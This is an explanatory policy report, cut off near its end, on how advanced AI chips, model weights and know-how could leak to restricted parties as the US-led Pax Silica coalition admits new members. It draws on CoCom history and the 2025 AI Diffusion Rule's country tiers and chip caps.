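# Export-Control Leakage When AI Supply-Chain Coalitions Admit New Countries

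## The coalitions, the goods they share, and how those goods leak

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods and technical information may leave a country, where they may go and who may use them. Since October 2022 the United States has used such controls to limit China's access to the chips used to train and run the largest AI models. It has also been bringing other governments into coalitions to secure the chips, chipmaking machines, electricity, minerals and money that AI depends on. These coalitions could undermine the export controls, because some of the countries with money or electricity to offer have weaker controls of their own, or close ties to China or Russia, and technology that reaches them may end up elsewhere.

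Leakage means any route by which a restricted party gains the use of controlled technology, whether or not anyone breaks a law. Diversion is the narrower case in which someone sends goods, without authorization, to a destination or user other than the declared one. A third country is neither the exporter nor the target of the controls, but the goods may pass through it.

### Pax Silica and its members

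The largest of these coalitions is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025. Its architect is Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, and governments join by signing a short declaration. Earlier US arrangements were narrower. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, lists the Chip 4 alliance and a series of bilateral mining agreements among them.

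Seven governments signed the Pax Silica Declaration on December 12, 2025. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) lists the same seven as a Japanese Foreign Ministry notice (2025), so the founding list is reliable. Secondary accounts are less reliable. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) among the first signers. Both attended the summit but signed only later.

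| Signed | Who | What they add |
|---|---|---|
| December 12, 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Chip design, memory chips, chipmaking materials, minerals |
| January 12 and 14, 2026 | Qatar, then the UAE | State investment funds, cheap energy |
| February 2026 | India | Chip designers, mineral processing |
| March and April 2026 | Sweden, Finland, Philippines | Network equipment (the Nordic pair); an industrial zone and nickel (Philippines) |
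| May 6, 2026 | Norway | Critical minerals |
| June 23 to 26, 2026 | European Union, Germany, Greece, Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan, Panama | Dutch chipmaking tools, lithium, copper, the Panama Canal |
| July 31, 2026 | Italy | Manufacturing |

Sources disagree on how many countries joined in the June week. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) names the nine joiners in the table and gives a total of 22, but MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the State Department named ten. Ten is probably right. Fourteen governments had signed by early May, and ten more makes the 24 signatories that Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges With Pax Silica* (2026) counted in June. The US notice in The Gilmer Mirror's *Norway Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026),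 though, calls Norway the fifteenth signatory, not the fourteenth. Italy then makes 25, the August total in *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington technology think tank ITIF. The identity of the tenth June joiner is less certain, because some lists add El Salvador, Paraguay and Portugal to the nine, which would make twelve.

A second document, the AI Opportunity Statement, adds to the confusion. The 35 countries that signed it at the June summit committed to light regulation and wider access to AI, but signing it does not make a country a member of Pax Silica. The clearest case of the mix-up is Estonia, which some lists say signed the founding declaration. According to the Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026), Estonia became an observer on June 25 and signed the declaration on AI. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced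 AI chips, has not signed the founding declaration either. Focus Taiwan (2026) describes it as a "non-signatory participant", and it has endorsed the coalition through a separate joint statement with the United States.

The founders already had much of the chip industry but lacked cheap power, ready capital and enough minerals from outside China. Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026) reports that China does about 80 percent of the world's rare-earth refining. Most of the 2026 members fill one of those gaps. The Philippines offered 4,000 acres for an industrial zone, Kazakhstan is to host a zone for minerals, and Panama offers a shipping route. India instead brings engineers, who can take what they know with them when they leave.

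US public money is a small part of the attraction. In March 2026 the State Department announced a $250 million fund to support the initiative. That would buy about 8,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip since 2022, at roughly $30,000 each. The largest data centers hold hundreds of thousands of chips. Larger sums would have to come from investors such as Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the UAE's Mubadala. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* discussed proposals to combine their money and observed that practical public-private partnerships had yet to appear.

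### What the signatories promised about protecting technology

The signatories promised very little. The declaration is non-binding, and Elcano's analysts read it mainly as a signal because it introduced no new semiconductor policy. On protection, the signatories "understand the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" for keeping sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from undue outside access or control. "Respective" means that each government keeps its existing controls, strong or weak, and agrees only that cooperation in enforcing them is important. The language on access is somewhat stronger, as signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the whole range of AI technology.

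NE Global printed a stronger version of the declaration, in which the signatories speak of "coordinating" enforcement against "countries or entities of concern" and of building "only" trusted networks that such countries do not control. Neither passage appears in the Australian government's copy or in the Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration*, posted in September 2026, and the government copies are more reliable. The stronger text may be an early draft that some governments wanted softened (Singapore and South Korea both trade heavily with China), but this is a guess.

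On November 15, 2026, ten coalition members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose full text is in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories were the first ten members to join, from the seven founders through India. The Netherlands, the European Union and Kazakhstan did not sign. The ten agreed on a definition of "sensitive technologies" that includes goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military advantage or undue economic leverage. They also resolved to set up working groups; five were proposed, including one on security and resilience. Israel described preventing the leakage of technological knowledge as a central aim, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. The declaration has no list of controlled items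 and does not require the signatories to license anything, so each still protects these technologies under its own law.

### Joining is one legal matter and receiving chips is another

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides who may receive chips under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The State Department runs Pax Silica but cannot grant BIS licenses, so signing the declaration does not entitle anyone to a chip.

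Governments expect coalition membership to improve their access to technology. When the UAE signed Pax Silica, its minister of state Saeed Al Hajeri spoke of access to technology that many countries lack, "but in a very structured way", and of faster US review of Emirati investments (The National, *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported similar hopes among Indian commentators, some of whom saw a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. These political expectations may be sound, but BIS has to act on them separately.

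One rack of chips can illustrate most of the EAR's vocabulary. When a company in Texas ships a rack of H100s to a data center in Japan, that is an export. If the Japanese owner then sells the rack to a firm in the Philippines, the shipment from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and US law applies even though neither party is American. If the Philippine firm later closes and another company in Manila takes over the machines, that is an in-country transfer, which means a change of user or use within one foreign country. Any of these steps may require a license, which is BIS's permission for the transaction described in the application. A license exception lets a seller who meets its published conditions ship without applying. The end user is the party abroad that finally receives and uses the item, not a freight company or reseller in between.

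TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan, and many of the chips never enter the United States. BIS still claims jurisdiction over them under its foreign direct product rule, because their makers rely on US technology and software.

Whether a step needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. BIS sorts destinations into Country Groups, which set how strictly it treats each country. A:5 contains 37 close partners, including Japan, Germany and (since 2018) India. A:6 is a shorter list of partners that includes Israel and Singapore. The D groups cover specific concerns, including national security (D:1), missile technology (D:4) and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia (D:5). A country can be in several groups.

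Pax Silica includes countries from several of these groups. Under a rule that BIS issued in October 2023, an H100 needed a license for any destination in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. The rule covered Kazakhstan (D:1), Qatar (D:4) and the UAE (then in D:4, though BIS has since changed its group), but not Singapore, the Philippines or Panama. Canada, which never signed the declaration, could receive H100s without a license, while Qatar, the eighth signatory, could not. The rule also applied to companies headquartered in China wherever they took delivery, so a Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary needed a license that a Singaporean firm did not.

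A license application requires the buyer to name the end user and lets BIS attach conditions before anything ships. Exports that need no license skip this step, so the government may know more about chips in Doha than about chips in a country it trusts.

### How BIS measures a chip

The EAR identify advanced chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which combines how many operations a chip performs with how long the numbers are:

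$$\text{TPP} = \text{operations per second, in trillions} \times \text{bit length of the operation}$$

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers the chip performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 gives about the same TPP. Nvidia also advertises figures twice as high, which assume that half of a model's numbers are zeros and can be skipped, but BIS does not count those. Multiplying by bit length stops a seller from getting under the limit by quoting the precision with the lowest speed, and where the results differ, BIS uses the highest.

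The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. Nvidia's older A100, at 312 × 16 = 4,992, is just over it, and the H100 has more than three times the threshold value. Smaller chips can still be controlled under a second measure, TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, which prevents makers from avoiding the controls by replacing one large chip with several small dense ones.

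TPP leaves out memory, so a chip with a low TPP can still be very useful. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with a TPP of about 2,400, but its memory is faster than the H100's, and memory speed often limits how quickly a trained model can answer users.

### Four kinds of leakage

The most familiar kind of leak is diversion, in which someone ships the chips onward. For example, a trading company in a third country orders 200 servers and names a local data center as the end user. When the crates arrive, it relabels them and sends them to Shenzhen. This is illegal under US law because the company re-exported without a license and lied about the end user. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, but the law is hard to enforce because the company, its staff and its warehouse are all outside the United States. The local government may have no law of its own against what they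 did, in which case cooperation in enforcing "respective policies" does not help much.

Access to chips can also leak without the chips moving. A Chinese AI company that cannot buy H100s could rent several thousand of them from a data center in a Pax Silica country, send its data over the network, train a model and download the result. This is called remote access, and it has been lawful for ordinary commercial purposes. BIS has long treated rented computing as a service rather than an exported item, and for licensing purposes it treats the company that operates the chips as the end user. In May 2025, BIS warned that a provider may need a license if it knows that a customer based in China is training models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but most customers do not disclose such uses. A separate rule on renting out advanced chips followed in November 2026.

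A trained model consists of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. If an American developer installs its best model in a Gulf data center to give nearby users quicker answers, a technician there could copy the files. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox or can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. Such copying is theft, a crime under most countries' laws on trade secrets and computer intrusion, whatever the export rules. The developer itself has generally needed no license to put the weights abroad, because the US government withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which included a control on model weights, before companies had to comply. The EAR also do not restrict weights that developers publish for anyone to download.

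Know-how is the hardest of the four to police. An engineer who has spent six years maintaining chipmaking machines at a plant in a member country might take a better-paid job at a chipmaker in China. Or the machines' maker might sell a Chinese plant a service contract and send technicians to fix what the plant could not have fixed alone. Controlled drawings and process recipes count as "technology" under the EAR, and sending them abroad or showing them to a foreign colleague inside the United States can require a license. General skill and experience are mostly uncontrolled, but since October 2022 Americans have needed a license to support advanced chip production in China, even when every item involved is foreign. That rule does not cover an Indian or Dutch engineer with no US passport or green card, so only the law at home can restrict what he or she does.

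A restricted party with money has therefore been able to use two of these four routes, renting and hiring, without breaking the law, so catching smugglers does not close them.

### When the loosest member sets the standard

People often compare a coalition of this sort to a chain with a weak link. The comparison holds under a condition that a little arithmetic makes plain. Let $c_j$ be what it costs to get a chip out of member $j$ and into restricted hands, counting bribes, middlemen and the risk of prison. Let $t_{ij}$ be the cost of moving the chip from member $i$ to member $j$. A smuggler who starts with a chip in country $i$ picks the cheapest way out:

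$$\min_j \,(t_{ij} + c_j)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that smuggling a chip directly out of a strict member costs $20,000 and out of a lax member costs $3,000. If shipping between the two costs $500 and nobody checks the shipment, a smuggler can get the chip out through the lax member for $3,500. When movement inside the coalition is free, every member's effective control is only as strong as the weakest member's.

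Parts of Pax Silica come close to this. Inside the European Union, most goods with both civilian and military uses cross borders without an export license, and under the October 2023 rule nobody needed a BIS license to re-export an H100 from one A:5 country to another. The coalition also plans to speed up trade among its members through projects such as Pax Pass, an application for moving AI goods across borders. But Pax Silica is not a customs union. A chip sent from Germany to Kazakhstan is still a re-export under the October 2023 rule and needs a license. Because BIS might refuse that license, $t_{ij}$ is large.

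The formula gives the price of the cheapest route out but not the volume that route can carry. A country that imports 2,000 advanced chips a year cannot leak 50,000 without a surge in orders that somebody at Nvidia or BIS ought to notice. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, so a small member with lax controls is more a nuisance than a catastrophe. The chain comparison is about right for model weights, because a single stolen copy is a complete loss. Know-how falls somewhere in between, because each engineer knows only part of what a chip plant needs and a rival has to hire many of them.

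Finally, smugglers can use countries inside or outside the coalition, so the cheapest route through any of them sets the cost of smuggling. If a route through a non-member already costs $2,000, admitting a country where it costs $3,000 does not make smuggling cheaper. Admission then matters only if it brings the new member more chips, lighter checks or more foreign engineers than it would have had anyway. In Southeast Asia, for example, only Singapore and the Philippines had signed the declaration as of June 2026, according to Asia Society, but data centers full of Nvidia chips operate in several neighboring countries that have not.

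## CoCom: how a Cold War control group dealt with countries outside it

From January 1950 until 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc and China through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris. By 1991 its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. Sweden, Austria, Singapore and South Korea, among others, stayed outside, and firms there could buy much of what CoCom members made and resell it to the Soviet bloc or China.

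### A shared list without a treaty

CoCom kept three lists of controlled goods, covering munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses. According to the US National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), members reviewed the lists on a four-year cycle and agreed on which countries to target. A government that wanted to sell the Soviet Union a machine from the more sensitive part of the industrial list had to ask the other members first, but it could decide alone on less sensitive goods.

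Every decision required unanimity, meaning that no member objected. A single government could therefore block a new control or keep an old one in place. The National Academies' 1987 study *Balancing the National Interest* defended the veto on new controls but criticized the veto on removing them as harmful. If one member insisted on keeping an outdated item on the list, the others might agree in Paris and then enforce the control laxly at home.

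*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes CoCom as a gentlemen's agreement, with no treaty and no penalties for members who ignored it. It puts CoCom's staff at about a dozen and its budget at roughly $500,000 a year. In practice, each government decided whether a sale needed CoCom's approval. In 1976 an American toolmaker, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, then agreed because similar presses were available from France, and asked CoCom for an exception. CoCom rejected the request because France, which had exported its presses without asking CoCom, never admitted to the sales.

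### Import certificates and delivery verifications

CoCom tracked goods through other countries mainly with two documents, the import certificate and the delivery verification, which members adopted in 1951. Suppose a West German firm wanted to sell a computer to a company in Vienna. Austria was not a CoCom member but had adopted at least part of the procedure.

1. The Viennese company asked the Austrian government for an import certificate, and promised that government not to re-export the computer without its approval.
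2. The West German seller attached the certificate to its application for an export license.
3. West Germany issued the license and the seller shipped the computer.
4. When the computer arrived, the Austrian authorities issued a delivery verification, which confirmed that it had come under Austrian export control. The seller could then hand this to its own government.

The import certificate proved that the Austrian government knew about the purchase and that the buyer had made a promise, but not that the computer would reach Vienna. The delivery verification confirmed that it had arrived, but could not show who used it or where it went a week later. What happened after arrival depended on whether Austria had a law against re-export and enforced it. The United States still has a version of this procedure, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *U.S. Import Certificate and Delivery Verification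 Procedure*.

Forged certificates were an early problem. The CFEP Drafting Group's *U.S. Policies on Enforcement of Controls* (1955), a staff study for the Eisenhower administration, found that governments had largely stopped the practice by sending copies of the certificates directly to one another. Matching a certificate to a particular shipment was harder. CIA's *A Meeting of the Sub-Committee on Export Controls 18th-20th November 1958* (1958), the minutes of a CoCom meeting, records that the British delegate favored putting invoice numbers on delivery verifications, but the chairman objected that this would mean more paperwork for businesses.

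Goods in transit were another gap, because a crate waiting in a bonded warehouse for the next ship never legally entered the country. In January 1955 CoCom members added a transit authorization certificate. Members were not supposed to let embargoed goods from another participating country pass through their territory to the Soviet bloc without one. The 1955 study also reported that about 80,000 tons of embargoed copper had reached the bloc in 1951. The import certificates were new that year, so the figure helps explain why governments wanted more checks but is weaker evidence of how well the checks worked.

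A country could also adopt the procedure only on paper. When a panel from the National Academies visited Singapore in early 1986, officials there described a working certificate system. The National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports* called it "largely mythical", because companies rarely applied for certificates and the government did not require them to. Singapore's exports were three times its gross domestic product, and its officials said close monitoring of the port would far exceed their resources.

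### Easier licensing in return for controls

By the 1980s some non-members were also starting to make controlled goods themselves. South Korean companies, for instance, were producing memory chips that would have needed a license in a CoCom country. CoCom members responded with what they called the Third Country Initiative, later Third Country Cooperation, and divided about 30 countries among themselves for negotiations. They asked each country to do five things:

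- issue import certificates and delivery verifications
- control re-exports of goods from CoCom countries
- control exports of its own products if they were on CoCom's lists
- cooperate in checks on buyers, before licensing and after shipment
- help with enforcement, including in ports and free-trade zones

The reward came from Section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act, the main US statute on exports with both civilian and military uses. If a country's controls were comparable in practice to those of CoCom members, the section required the US government to give it similar licensing treatment. US officials used this as a bargaining tool and granted the nine benefits in installments as a country made progress. The National Academies recorded which countries had received them by late 1990.

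| Country | Benefits received | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 8 of 9, from June 1986 | Close to the treatment of a CoCom member |
| Finland | 8 of 9, from August 1987 | The same |
| Austria | 4 of 9, December 1987 to March 1988 | No individual license for sales to government agencies; license decisions normally in 15 days, at most 30; some re-exports to China without US approval |
| Sweden | 3 of 9, July 1987 | No individual license for most sales to government agencies and state-controlled companies |
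| Singapore | 2 of 9, October 1987 | No individual license for sales to government agencies |
| South Korea | None yet (signed 1987, ratified 1989) | Sales to government agencies and faster decisions, due in late 1990 |

The ninth benefit, nearly license-free trade, was still a proposal for CoCom members, and no outside country qualified for it. Two of the other eight were obsolete by 1990, including one that Singapore had. The National Academies judged that only a few of the benefits had significant value, chiefly larger bulk licenses, freer re-export and a broad general license. Sweden and Singapore had none of these.

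So Singapore, a port that the 1986 panel thought smugglers could use "with virtual impunity", received the least valuable package. This was arguably how a conditional reward should work, since Singapore had done less to earn one, but the rewards were also a weak inducement for a country that depended on trade. During the panel's visit, Singapore's *Business Times* complained that Washington had offered no incentives while asking for controls on goods that buyers could get elsewhere. It also objected that India had obtained easier terms, which required it to control only technology of US origin.

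### Did the bargain reduce diversion?

CoCom's dealings with countries outside it probably reduced leakage somewhat in Europe, though the evidence is thin and consists mostly of new laws and officials' opinions rather than counts of diverted goods. After smugglers opened companies in Sweden solely to send technology to the Warsaw Pact, Sweden set up a system of end-use certificates in 1982, with checks on facilities before sensitive American computers arrived and follow-up visits every 12 months. At the end of 1984 Austria adopted a policy of applying the country of origin's restrictions to each import, including those on re-export. In 1986 European officials and businesspeople told the National Academies panel that the neutral countries were no longer as serious a problem as East Asia.

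Both reforms came years before the United States granted either country a benefit under section 5(k). The two governments may have been hoping for easier licensing, but American pressure and embarrassment over publicized smuggling cases are also plausible causes. The benefits may have done more to keep the controls in place than to get them adopted.

There were also good reasons to doubt the design. The United States offered the reward, but CoCom as a whole offered third countries no economic benefit for cooperating and no real penalty for refusing. Most members rarely restricted sales of controlled goods to countries that CoCom did not target. The 1987 National Academies study called surveillance of exports to third countries "the weakest link in the multilateral system". Japan, for example, did not check how buyers used the goods or what happened to them after delivery, and it did not require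 approval for re-exports. A trading company in Singapore that could not get an American machine might therefore buy a Japanese one.

Third countries also mostly refused to control their own products. The early agreements with the European neutrals covered selected goods from CoCom countries but usually left out locally made ones. This gap grew as more countries learned to make such goods. The United States alone imposed re-export rules, which annoyed even close allies. Many European firms told the panel that they were trying to redesign their products to avoid American parts. According to the National Academies, British officials had doubts about verification, but in 1990 they still thought some third-country initiative was better than none.

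### Toshiba and Kongsberg: a leak through full members

CoCom's most notorious leak came from companies in two member countries, Japan and Norway, not through a third country. In 1980 a Soviet trade organization sought machines that could cut quieter submarine propellers. It approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. The state-owned Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg supplied the computers that guided the machines.

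CoCom banned sales to the Soviet bloc of machine tools that could move along three or more axes independently. The milling machines that Toshiba Machine agreed to sell to the Soviet Union in its first contract, in April 1981, had nine. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports that the contract covered four machines, each two stories high and weighing over 220 tonnes, for $17.4 million. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry, MITI, that they were a two-axis model for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg gave the Norwegian authorities a matching story about its computers. A second contract, worth $10.7 million, in April 1983 covered four five-axis machines, which Toshiba Machine passed off as drilling equipment.

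Import certificates would not have helped because, as Wrubel points out, the companies did not try to hide the destination by routing the machines through another country. They lied about what the machines were, and nobody at MITI compared the license with the cargo. In 1986 MITI had 11 people to review roughly 4,000 applications a year for exports to communist countries. After visiting Japan early that year, the National Academies panel reported no evidence that Japanese firms had ever shipped banned technology directly to the Warsaw Pact, even though most of the eight machines had been running in Leningrad for over a year.

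Japanese and Pentagon officials gave different accounts of how the violation was discovered, though both could be true. Japanese officials said that Wako Koeki's Moscow manager had tried to blackmail his colleagues and wrote to CoCom in December 1985 when they did not pay. Pentagon officials said that they had pieced the case together from a series of clues. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's in-house journal, dates the first US intelligence to early or mid-1986. Japan denied the allegation, and in December 1986 it rejected a second approach, relying on information from Toshiba itself. Japan admitted the violation only between May and July 1987, after the American press had reported the story.

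Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of over $100 million, more than three times the price of the eight machines. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives, but only over spare parts and software. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that the three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had run out.

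Japan then raised the maximum prison term for such offenses from three years to five and planned to more than double its number of inspectors. Norway proposed extending its own time limit from two years to ten. In August 1988 the US Congress passed *Multilateral export control violations*, a section of the U.S. Code that imposes two to five years of sanctions on foreign companies whose breaches of CoCom controls substantially strengthened the Soviet bloc in critical military technologies. The Reagan administration had opposed sanctions and blamed weak national control systems instead. CoCom members agreed to meet a common licensing and enforcement standard by April 1991, but insisted that their measures need only be equally effective, not identical.

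Estimates of the damage to the US Navy varied too widely to be of much use, from $1 billion to $100 billion. The Toshiba machines were only part of the leak. Norwegian investigators found that firms from four CoCom members, France, Britain, Italy and West Germany, had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

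### Where the comparison with AI chips fails

CoCom members could ask Austria or Singapore to control certain goods because they had already agreed on a list of those goods. Pax Silica's members have no common list, so an equivalent of the 5(k) bargain would have to refer to American rules, which other members may not apply to their own exports.

The United States has more leverage over AI chips than it had over machine tools. US export law did not apply to the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale because the sale involved no American goods or technology. The law does cover Nvidia's Taiwanese-made chips, and a country that loses access to them cannot simply order an equivalent from Japan. Permission to buy these chips in large numbers is also a much stronger incentive than the few weeks of waiting that section 5(k) typically saved.

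CoCom faced nothing really like rented computing. The Soviet navy needed the milling machines in Leningrad because a propeller, unlike the output of a chip, can't be sent over a network. A data center in a Pax Silica country, though, could hold a valid import certificate and a truthful delivery verification for every chip it owned and still rent them all to an AI developer in Shenzhen.

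## The AI Diffusion Rule: country tiers, chip caps and a control on model weights

In the 1980s the United States offered easier licensing to countries that tightened their export controls. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It applied a far more exact version of the 1980s bargain to AI, in which a country's place on a list determined how much computing power its companies could buy. The rule required a license to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, anywhere in the world, but relaxed that requirement by different amounts for different buyers. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how much leakage it would have prevented.

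The worldwide requirement was meant to reveal sales the government had not been seeing. Under the October 2023 rule, a seller could ship H100s to Singapore or Malaysia without telling the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) who would use them. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries not covered by the controls to buy controlled chips. It also argues that every export carries some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is in an allied country with strong controls.

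### Three tiers of countries

The regulation never uses the word "tier", but lawyers soon started using it, for instance in Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS said it chose partners whose governments had measures against diversion and whose firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. Companies in these countries could buy chips without a license if they signed a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group. The certificate had to go to BIS only once the buyer's purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

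This exception depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where its data center was. A company headquartered in Poland could not use it for a data center in Frankfurt, because Poland was not on the list.

Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5, including China and Russia. The strict rules for them did not change, and BIS would review any application under a presumption of denial, including one from a Chinese company's subsidiary in Paris.

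All other countries were in Tier 2, about 120 of them by the count of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. They included India, Israel, Singapore, the UAE, Brazil and Switzerland, although Switzerland had earned nearly the same treatment as a CoCom member in 1986. Twenty of the 37 countries in Country Group A:5, a group of close partners that had been receiving H100s without a license, were in Tier 2.

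At least twelve Pax Silica signatories were in Tier 2 under the rule, including two of the seven founders, Israel and Singapore. The State Department has chosen members largely for what they can supply, whereas BIS judged countries on how well they could prevent diversion. A country such as Qatar or Kazakhstan looks much better on the first criterion than on the second.

### What a Tier 2 country could buy

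For each Tier 2 country, BIS set a default allocation of 790,000,000 TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. The figure comes from the regulatory text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces; AGORA is a Georgetown University archive of AI laws. At about 15,800 TPP per H100, the allocation converts as follows:

$$\frac{790{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} = 50{,}000 \text{ H100s}$$

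BIS would review license applications with a presumption of approval until a country's total reached about 50,000 H100s, and would deny them after that. Iceland and India had the same allocation. A government that gave Washington suitable assurances could get up to double the allocation, or about 100,000 H100s. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count toward the total.

BIS intended the allocation to let companies in these countries build any model "short of the frontier". A rough calculation suggests that it was more generous than that. The rule's threshold for a frontier model was $10^{26}$ training operations. Suppose that a country put all 50,000 H100s into one cluster and got 40 percent of their rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second, a plausible figure for a large training run. Then the time needed to reach the threshold is

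$$\frac{10^{26}}{50{,}000 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4} \approx 5.1 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

or about two months. In practice a country's chips would arrive over three years and go to many buyers, so few countries would have had such a cluster. But the allocation did not rule one out, and BIS would have had to prevent it through the conditions on individual licenses.

A separate exception let each smaller buyer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license. That is about 1,700 H100s, which would cost roughly $50 million. BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not multiply its limit by creating subsidiaries. The seller had to send BIS a certificate from the buyer within 30 days of shipping and give advance notice of any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP, about 200 H100s.

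This exception was probably the easiest part of the rule to abuse. BIS counted only licensed chips toward a country's allocation, so small orders under the exception did not use it up. Thirty trading companies with no visible common owner could together have imported 51,000 H100s in a year, slightly more than the country's allocation for three years. Pooling the chips afterwards would have broken the rules, since the exception did not cover transfers within the country. BIS would have had certificates from all thirty companies, more than it would have had under the October 2023 rule, but someone would still have had to review them and inspect the companies to detect the pooling.

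### Validated data-center operators

The largest quantities of chips could go to operators that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved in advance as validated end users. These operators did not need a license for each shipment, and their chips did not count toward a country's allocation (BIS, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025).

A universal validated end user had to have its headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 partner countries. One approval let it build data centers anywhere outside Tier 3, subject to limits on its worldwide computing power:

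- at most 25 percent could be in Tier 2 countries
- at most 7 percent could be in any one Tier 2 country
- an American company had to keep at least half in the United States

An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore put up to 250,000 of them in Tier 2 countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them, such as Malaysia. Because the limits rose with the company's total computing power, they kept most of it in trusted countries without setting a fixed number for any country.

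A national validated end user could come from any country outside Tier 3 but needed a separate approval for each country where it wanted to operate. Its limit was a set amount that rose over time.

| Who could receive the chips | Limit in TPP | H100s, about |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer using the small-order exception, per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| One Tier 2 country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
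| The same country, with the largest increase for government assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| One national validated operator in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| The same operator, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| The same operator, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The rule limited the number of chips held by large buyers that BIS had not vetted. The press often described it as a cap of 50,000 chips per country, which is misleading, because by 2027 a Tier 2 country with two national operators and three American companies of the size above could have held 50,000 + 640,000 + 210,000 = 900,000 chips.

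Vetted operators could not have ties to foreign military or intelligence users that BIS restricts, or depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies. Their data centers had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's security standard for its most sensitive unclassified data in commercial clouds, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The conditions banned windows in the server areas and required either roving guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services, and former employees of Chinese companies needed extra vetting.

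Operators also had to track chips in transit, report any loss within 30 days and file an inventory every six months. National operators had to list their customers as well, and explain how they could prove that chips had not left the country. The regulation suggested doing this by measuring how quickly the chips respond to signals from secure servers nearby.

BIS could inspect an operator's records and revoke its status if it broke the conditions. Revocation would stop further deliveries but would not retrieve 100,000 chips already on site. The operator also had to have procedures to prevent seizure of the chips, though these would probably achieve little against the host government. BIS had some leverage over that government, because national operators in Tier 2 depended on an arrangement between it and Washington that either side could end.

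### A license for model weights

The rule also created the first US export control on model weights, under the classification number ECCN 4E091. It covered the unpublished weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) summarizes the definition.

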